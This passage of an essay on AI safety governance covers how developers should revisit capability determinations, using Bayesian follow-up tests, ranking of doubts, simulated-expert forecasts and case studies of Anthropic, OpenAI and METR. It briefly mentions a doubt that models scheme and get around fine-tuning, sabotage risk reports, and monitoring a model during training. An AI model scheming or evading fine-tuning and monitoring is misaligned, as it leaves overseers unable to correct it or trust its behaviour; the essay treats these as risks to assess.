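| 5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The 60% row is possible even if the developer has measured the sensitivity of 0.8 correctly. The follow-up would detect 240 of the 300 dangerous models, but these could include all 150 that the original test caught, leaving only 90 of the 150 it missed, or 60%. The share could be lower only if the true sensitivity were below 0.8, which could happen if the developer estimated it with the same faulty software.

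In the last row, the follow-up is as likely to give a positive result for a harmless model as for a dangerous one that the first test missed, so neither result changes the probability of error. This could happen if an evaluator wrote new tasks but ran them in software that still deletes the model's reasoning after every step. The developer might feel reassured by two negative tests, but it would have learned nothing from the second.

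Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. If *C* is the claim that the model is below the threshold, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two negative results, then:

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) ÷ P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) ÷ P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

The second result raises confidence in the claim most when it would be likely if the claim were true but surprising otherwise. In the example with an 80% share, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.818, or 1.16, which raises confidence from 82.4% to 95.7%. With the shared flaw in the last row, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so confidence doesn't change.

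A follow-up test should therefore change whatever was wrong with the original test in the story. If the software was at fault, the developer needs new software, and if the proxy task was at fault, a trial with people may be better than another automated test. Repeating the original test many times helps to check a story about too few attempts, but not most others.

### Which stories to test first

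Developers can't test every story at once. In their work with Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, Barrett and colleagues propose an order for investigating defeaters, which are doubts about a claim. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted each doubt about it or accepted what remains as a minor risk. Until then, every claim that depends on it is also unsupported, up to the main conclusion. The developer has to deal with every doubt eventually, but a sensible order lets it find a fatal one sooner.

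The method has three steps:

1. Start with doubts about the logic of the argument. If the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, better evidence for the premises won't help.
2. Next, take the doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because those changes could make other investigations a waste of effort.
3. Rank the rest by a score, with probability, impact and effort each on a scale from 0 to 1:

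Score = (*w*ₚ × probability + *w*ᵢ × impact) ÷ (*w*ₑ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise confidence in the main claim, and effort is the work needed to resolve it. The *w* terms are weights that the team sets in advance.

They illustrate the score with hypothetical values for two doubts about a company's plan to shut down a model if a new kind of attack appears. The first is that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks (probability 0.75, impact 0.08, effort 0.6). The second is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure (probability 0.65, impact 0.03, effort 0.8). With equal weights, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first.

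The formula's impact values are about ten times smaller than its probabilities, so they hardly affect the score. The authors partly acknowledge this weakness and recommend checking how the ranking changes with different weights. Adding probability and impact also lets a story score highly because it is probably true, even if it would make almost no difference. The table shows this with two invented stories about the 4.1% determination, measuring impact as the rise in the probability of error.

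| | Old software hid much of the model's ability | Evaluators tested a slightly older version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on sensitivity | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 0.88 |
| Probability that the story is true | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rise in the probability of error if true | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with probability and impact added | 1.07 | 1.62 |
| Score with probability and impact multiplied | 0.11 | 0.01 |

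Under the original formula, the developer would investigate the older version first, though confirming that story would raise the probability of error only from 4.1% to 4.9%. If the developer multiplied probability by impact, it would investigate the software first. This rule is better for a capability determination because the main reason to test a story is that the result might change the verdict.

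Any score will leave out some relevant considerations. For example, one experiment may settle whether several stories are true, and confirming one story may make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that when scarce experts or equipment become available, the tests that need them should get priority. A quick check of existing records should nearly always come before a new experiment.

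### Confidence in a seven-part argument

The Bayesian example concerns one test, but a determination has several premises, and a pre-mortem may cast doubt on any of them. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part argument in which 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each part, so even a little more doubt about one part would lower confidence in the whole below 95%.

Their argument is about whether a company could notice a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The argument has seven parts. Six are the evidence for each stage and the assumption that this evidence is relevant, and the seventh is the assumption that the stages follow one another without delay.

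They combined the parts in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes the parts are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a minimum that holds even if the parts are related. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the parts, the product was about 17%, while the sum of doubts method gave a result below zero, which they treated as zero.

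The two methods nearly agree when confidence in each part is high. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, so both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% confidence in the whole. With 95% confidence in each part, adding the doubts gives a minimum of 65% for the whole, and multiplying the confidence levels gives 70%. If all seven parts were true or false together, however, confidence in the whole would be 95%. A developer that rejects the low figures because the parts are related should be able to explain how closely they are related.

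A confidence of 99.3% leaves only about a 1 in 140 chance of error, and even one plausible story can raise that chance far higher. If a story lowers confidence in a single part to 90%, the product of the confidences in all the parts falls from 95% to 86%. People's judgments are also unreliable when they are this certain. In Friedman's study, officials who gave a probability of 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

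These figures describe confidence in an argument, not the probability that the model is safe. Having 70% confidence in the argument doesn't imply a 30% chance that the model is above the threshold.

Under both methods, adding any uncertain claim also lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a vague one that leaves its assumptions unstated. The best way to raise the total is to find separate lines of support. If two independent arguments for the same claim each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. As with the two tests, a shared flaw would remove most of that benefit.

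### Probability estimates from language models

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models to estimate the probability that each doubt was justified. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their 50 "experts" were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

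They applied it to eight doubts about the cyber safety case by Goemans and colleagues. Seven received estimates from 62% to 73%, including 66% for the doubt that evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks and 73% for the doubt that attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, received 19%. When the researchers repeated it ten times, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

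The small variation shows the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. Copies of one model can agree because they make the same mistake, even when they play different roles. The process also gives more weight to simulated experts whose answers change least between rounds, which could reward stubbornness.

The researchers tested the method on 100 resolved Metaculus questions and reported that its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster can achieve this without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that happen overall. The model's probabilities were less extreme than the human ones, which may explain some of its advantage in calibration.

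Forecasting questions also have definite answers, whereas several of the doubts are too vague to be clearly false. One was that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring". It's hard to know what a 71% chance of that means, or what evidence would show the estimate was wrong.

Taken literally, the estimates would put the chance that none of the eight doubts was justified at about 0.03%, if the doubts were independent. The researchers don't draw that conclusion, because the safety case was a template and they expected further work to resolve most of its doubts. The estimates may show that the template was unfinished, but seven of the doubts have such similar scores that the estimates offer almost no help in choosing among them.

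A developer could repeat the exercise with a current model and more specific stories. It could include each story's opposite to check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%, as well as doubts that experts have already settled. If the model's estimates were about 65% for both the refuted doubts and the confirmed ones, they would be useless for setting priorities.

### Writers and estimators in separate groups

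The explanation effect would be smaller if the people who judge the stories were not the people who write them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour for estimating the risk of AI catastrophes. One group writes detailed scenarios, and a group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and starts again with a new scenario.

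The proposal is based on an existing programme under American terrorism insurance law, in which the government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and they estimate their losses. The insurers don't write the scenario, so they have no stake in whether people believe it.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second. For an imagined catastrophe with a frequency of *λ* per year and an average loss of *ξ*, the expected annual loss is *λξ*. An analyst who doesn't use scenarios has a probability *π* of noticing the risk, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ* on average. For example, if the frequency is 1% a year, the average loss is $10 billion and *π* is 0.3, the expected loss is $100 million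 a year and the analyst underestimates it by $70 million on average.

The model doesn't prove that the process would work, because it assumes that analysts without scenarios can't do better than those with them and that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If reading a vivid scenario makes its outcome seem more likely, the errors will lean in one direction, and repeating the exercise won't remove them. The authors find that if underwriters share the writers' anxiety, the process could cause a false alarm that an analyst without scenarios would have avoided. They argue that sceptical underwriters could correct the writers' exaggerations. They report no trial and suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

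Insurers can also draw on experience of buildings, injuries and interrupted business when they estimate losses from an attack. No profession has comparable experience of AI models turning out to exceed a capability threshold.

For a capability determination, the threshold already fixes the size of the loss, so the estimators should instead judge how likely the story's mechanism is and how sensitive the test would be if that mechanism were real. They should work from the written record of each story and should not have attended a session in which everyone accepted the harm as fact.

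The estimators should also judge how likely it is that the assessment failed in the way a story describes, separately from how likely the rest of the story is. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios rich in causal detail, which helps people see where they could intervene. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing. A story with five steps that each have a 70% chance has only a 17% chance of happening in full (0.7⁵). If the story's only claim about the assessment is that the software hid the model's ability, the estimators should judge that claim and ignore how the attackers raised their money.

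The proposal also calls for publishing the scenarios, though its authors acknowledge that malicious actors might learn from them. Developers could publish only the probabilities and the general type of error.

### The objection of false precision

Many safety engineers distrust numbers like these. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues also cite a review which found that such methods sometimes gave implausible results and that supporters usually illustrated the methods with examples instead of testing them. Even the creators of Assurance 2.0 advise using its probabilities mainly to compare arguments or decide where to do more work, because the absolute values mean little.

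The same criticism applies to the worked example. Its answer of 4.1% looks exact, but both inputs are guesses. If reasonable people could put the prior between 10% and 50% and the sensitivity between 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of error could be anywhere from 1% to 33%. A decision-maker who sees only "4.1%" will think the assessors know much more than they do.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent these errors, and it makes them harder to measure. Friedman had some officials use standard verbal terms instead of percentages, and statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Officials who used percentages were similarly overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time.

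These were quick answers to a survey, and careful assessors may do better. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found too little confidence, so applying a standard correction to every capability assessment would be wrong. Feedback can help, though. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so even the better group was too confident.

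Assessors can also use numbers to find disagreements that they would miss if they used only words. Suppose two assessors both call an error "unlikely". One starts with a prior of 30% and assumes the test has a sensitivity of 0.9, which gives a 4.1% probability of error. The other starts with 10% and assumes a sensitivity of 0.5, which gives 5.3%. If a check confirms that the sensitivity was 0.5, the first assessor's probability rises to 17.6% and the second's doesn't change. The remaining difference comes from their priors, so they can look for evidence on how likely the model was to be dangerous before anyone tested it.

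This benefit doesn't depend on any of the numbers being exactly right, so the assessors can use them to compare stories and choose tests, but they shouldn't present a single final percentage as a measurement. They should record a range for each input, their reasons for it and the resulting range for the probability of error. Before a follow-up test, they should also write down how much each possible result would change their estimate.

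## How findings lead to a reassessment

A developer that finds a higher probability of error still has to decide how to respond. It can keep the determination, change it or give it up, and it can add safeguards in any of these cases. The table lists eight possible responses to a failure story that remains after duplicates are merged.

| Response | Finding that justifies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
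| Reject the story with reasons | The error did not occur, or was too small to affect the verdict | If the rejection is wrong, the error now has a written defence |
| Rerun a test | The design was sound, but evaluators used too few attempts or faulty software | Evaluators' time |
| Add a new test | The old tests could not have detected the ability, however well evaluators ran them | Scarce experts' time, and another chance of a false positive |
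| Narrow the determination | The evidence covers only some attackers or conditions of use | Decision-makers lose reassurance about the rest |
| Give it an expiry date | The evidence is good, but prices, tools or rival models are changing | Repeated assessments, some of which find nothing new |
| Move to "cannot be ruled out" | The story is plausible, and no available test can settle it | The verdict loses its meaning if every model receives it |
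| Apply the higher safeguards as a precaution | The risk of waiting for more evidence outweighs the cost of the safeguards | Restrictions on legitimate users, extra computing and delay |
| Withdraw the determination | A premise is false, and the remaining evidence doesn't support the verdict | A delayed or restricted product, for nothing if the finding was a false alarm |

A developer will often combine these responses, for example by applying safeguards for a month while it reruns a test. Withdrawing a determination means only that the developer no longer has good grounds for saying that the model is below the threshold, though the model may in fact be below it.

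Rejecting a finding is the easiest response to do badly. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps. That was a reasonable start, but the published review gives no result to support that judgment. A stronger rejection would report the results of repeating a few tests with the missing techniques.

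A developer can also narrow a determination too far. "The model does not reach CB-2 for teams that use no other current AI model" may be true, but few real teams would fit that description. The developer still has to decide what protects the public from teams that do use other models.

A developer can also act on a doubt without changing its conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but it acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. Even if the determination was wrong, Anthropic had done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

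### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let *B* be the loss that stronger safeguards would prevent, on average, if the model is above the threshold. Let *C* be their cost if it is below. The safeguards are worth applying when the probability *p* that the model is above the threshold satisfies:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 20 times *C*, the developer should act when *p* is above 4.8%. In the previous section's worked example, *p* was 4.1% before anyone told the story about weak elicitation, 17.6% if the story was right, and 4.3% after a negative follow-up test. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards once it accepts the story and can lift them if the follow-up is negative.

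If *B* is 50 times *C*, the cutoff is 2%, and the safeguards are worth having at every stage of the example, even before the pre-mortem. If *B* is only 5 times *C*, the cutoff is 16.7%, so close to 17.6% that a small disagreement about the story would determine whether the safeguards are worth having. Nobody can measure *B* precisely, but trying a few values shows whether a follow-up test could change the decision, so a developer can skip an expensive test that couldn't.

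False alarms become likely when a pre-mortem produces many stories. Suppose 20 stories are all wrong and the developer runs an independent test of each, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the developer acts only after a second independent test agrees, the chance falls to about 5% (1 − 0.9975²⁰). However, if each test detects 80% of dangerous models, requiring two positive results lowers the detection rate to 64%.

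A sensible compromise is to apply reversible safeguards after the first positive result and withdraw the determination only after the second. If the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the reversible step is to delay publication.

### An owner, a deadline and a written disposition

Each story should have one named owner, a deadline and a disposition, which is a signed record of the chosen response and why it was chosen. Without an owner, everyone can assume somebody else is looking into the story, and warnings can go unheeded, as they did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The owner needs access to the test records and the authority to order a new test. Someone who didn't design the disputed test would be better placed to judge it.

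Anthropic already sets dates and written outcomes for some of its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as 1 January 2027 and the test of success as a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. An entry for a failure story could likewise give a date and a written outcome, along with a person's name.

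Deadlines can make the work worse. Anthropic's 2024 review reports that one round of evaluations finished three days late, which gave the teams time to improve their elicitation. An owner should be able to ask for more time, but the determination should move to "cannot be ruled out" during the extension so that delays in checking the model don't benefit the people who want to release it.

The response should be agreed before anyone knows the result of the follow-up test. Take the test proposed earlier for the story about asking Mythos 5.1 each question many times, and suppose that generalists who see one answer accept 40 serious mistakes per 100 questions. The agreement might then look like this, with invented figures:

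| Mistakes accepted with twenty answers | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| 36 or more | Reject the story and record the result |
| 21 to 35 | Keep the current safeguards and run a longer trial within 60 days |
| 20 or fewer | Move CB-2 to "cannot be ruled out" and decide on further safeguards within a week |

If the result is 22 and the participants haven't agreed on cutoffs in advance, an assessor who favours release can point out that people still accepted plenty of mistakes. A challenger can reply that the number fell by almost half. Both statements are true, and the more senior person will probably win. The cutoffs in the table are arbitrary, but the participants chose them before they knew which side they would favour.

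### Where a finding could enter the published frameworks

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, so a determination in effect expires after at most six months. The policy has no separate procedure for reopening one.

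Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new doubt about a model it has already assessed doesn't trigger an extra analysis, so a misuse scenario that challengers raise a week after a Risk Report could wait almost six months unless somebody chooses to act sooner.

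A pre-mortem would fit best just before approval, when experts have drafted a Risk Report and Anthropic asks for internal feedback on weaknesses in the method and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes with the draft to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate, then share the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Failure stories submitted as feedback would reach all of them. But Anthropic announced its CB-2 determinations for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in system cards, so a pre-mortem could affect the release only if Anthropic held it before publishing the card.

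Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no numerical safety margin. Under a superseded 2025 version, the company could deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and assessors decided how far was enough. Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The Trust can also request a review, but a disputed CB-2 determination wouldn't require one.

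Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. The group could receive failure stories along with the test results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that OpenAI hadn't specified a level of assurance, so outsiders couldn't tell how sure the company had to be. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

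In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California law and the EU's Code of Practice, but kept its older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). It began rewriting the older framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, so that tests can give a warning before a model reaches one. A failure story in which weak elicitation hid a model's capabilities would raise the question of whether the alert threshold is low enough. Internal governance bodies review the company's response when a model reaches a critical level.

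The safety chapter of the EU Code, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rule on reopening a determination. Developers that sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, allow for a safety margin when deciding whether risks are acceptable, and use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. A story that experts have confirmed with a test would clearly be a reasonable ground, but one that is only convincing might not be, and the developer makes the first judgment about which kind it has.

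### Astra and ChatGPT agent

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general instruction. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments as the grounds for OpenAI's judgment about Astra, and doesn't mention a pre-mortem.

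OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, so the announcement ended a series of below-threshold verdicts but didn't withdraw one about Astra. The announcement also wasn't based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved in the attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the attack and the evidence about Astra as separate developments.

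Before reaching a final verdict, OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored Astra's actions during training and testing, and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical. If it had decided otherwise, it would have paused work and spent more on computing because of a false alarm.

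ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks with other software, was an easier case. In July 2025 OpenAI treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had published plans for stronger biological safeguards a month earlier because its models were approaching the threshold. It could therefore apply the safeguards and release the product without first determining what the agent could do.

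With Astra, the safeguards were less ready. According to the 2025 critique, OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, the company was still strengthening its controls while parts of the work were at a standstill. A precaution is much easier to take if the developer has prepared it in advance.

The two cases also left the public with different information. OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent was a precaution, made without finding that the agent had the dangerous ability. Its rating of Astra moved from an open question to a positive finding, which gave later models a clear reference point. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November and rated it Critical, up from High for the previous cyber model.

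### A threshold that Anthropic reached by expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on its threshold for automated AI research. That threshold isn't about misuse, but the change is unusually well documented because a share offering required the company to file and amend a prospectus while METR was reviewing the evidence. The table draws on *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares the filings.

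| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators point to a speed-up of less than 2, the level that counts as a doubling |
| 26 October | Its prospectus warns that it might notice a significant speed-up only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and calculates a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report |
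| 9 November | The system card for Mythos 5.2 puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | The prospectus states that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible because the card concerns one model, while the policy also counts a doubling the company expects. The order of events doesn't show that METR's review caused the change.

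The case shows how awkward a single cutoff can be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. The estimate was 1.97 and the cutoff was 2, so the verdict depended on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess for October was a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

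A rule agreed in advance could have dealt with this. If Anthropic had promised to act only on a central estimate of 2 or more, 1.97 would have required no action. If it had promised to treat crossing the threshold as something that "cannot be ruled out" whenever the plausible range included 2, the October estimate would have triggered a response on its own. The second rule is safer, but it would produce many more false alarms. If the range were proportionally as wide as METR's, even a central estimate of 1.4 would trigger a response.

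Basing the verdict on expectations has an advantage, since much of the evidence arrives after the research it describes, but it also makes the verdict harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them. The company had published its plans for this threshold, including detailed logs of all critical AI development work, but it announced on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it.

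### Pressures against acting

In some experiments, people who had done a pre-mortem were no more likely to take corrective action. A developer also has commercial reasons to do nothing. In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". A shorter schedule leaves less time for unplanned tests, though faster tests aren't necessarily worse.

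Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. Legal experts told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the demands of the stock market could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can resist those demands because it can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave an example very close to a disputed determination. In a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, he said, founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees' control. NPR reported no case of this happening.

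There is some evidence that a company can accept a delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, in the same month, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Six weeks is a long delay when only a few months separate the leading American developers. But Anthropic chose this delay and said no incident had prompted it. Stopping a finished product because a challenger has found a flaw in the assessment would be harder, since customers may be waiting and the assessors would have to admit a mistake.

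The simplest remedy is for the developer to reserve time for follow-up tests in the release schedule before it runs the pre-mortem. Otherwise, it will treat every misuse scenario that hasn't been ruled out as a threat to the launch date. If it reserves three weeks and doesn't need them, it loses little. Nobody has tested whether reserving time changes decisions about AI models.

Staff may also hesitate to write down their doubts, because after a disaster, lawyers, regulators and journalists would all want to see a memo warning that a test had missed something. Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning that the company may fail to identify correctly which capabilities require restriction. Such a general statement protects a company from complaints that it hid the risk, without embarrassing any individual. A specific statement, such as "The harness deleted the model's reasoning, and we released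 the model anyway," is much more useful to a reviewer, but it also puts the person who wrote it at much greater risk.

Several protections in Anthropic's policy could help. At least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Reports. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. But an honest error of judgment isn't a breach, so a challenger whose story has been ignored might have nothing to report. If the policy also required a written disposition for every story, a missing one would be a breach. The outside firm that reviews Anthropic's procedural compliance about once a year could then check for missing dispositions, though it doesn't judge whether the verdicts were right.

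A pre-mortem can come too late to change the current decision. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review earlier. METR published its review 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A review that late can still improve the next decision.

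Outside reviewers have less to lose by disagreeing, but the developer can limit what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

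Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stronger remedy. Under his plan, Mathur reports, independent evaluators would have access similar to employees', and regulators could block a model's release or even its internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. A regulator with that power could require the developer to answer a failure story regardless of the release date. False alarms would also be more disruptive, because the developer could no longer overrule a mistaken objection and would have to wait for the regulator to withdraw it.
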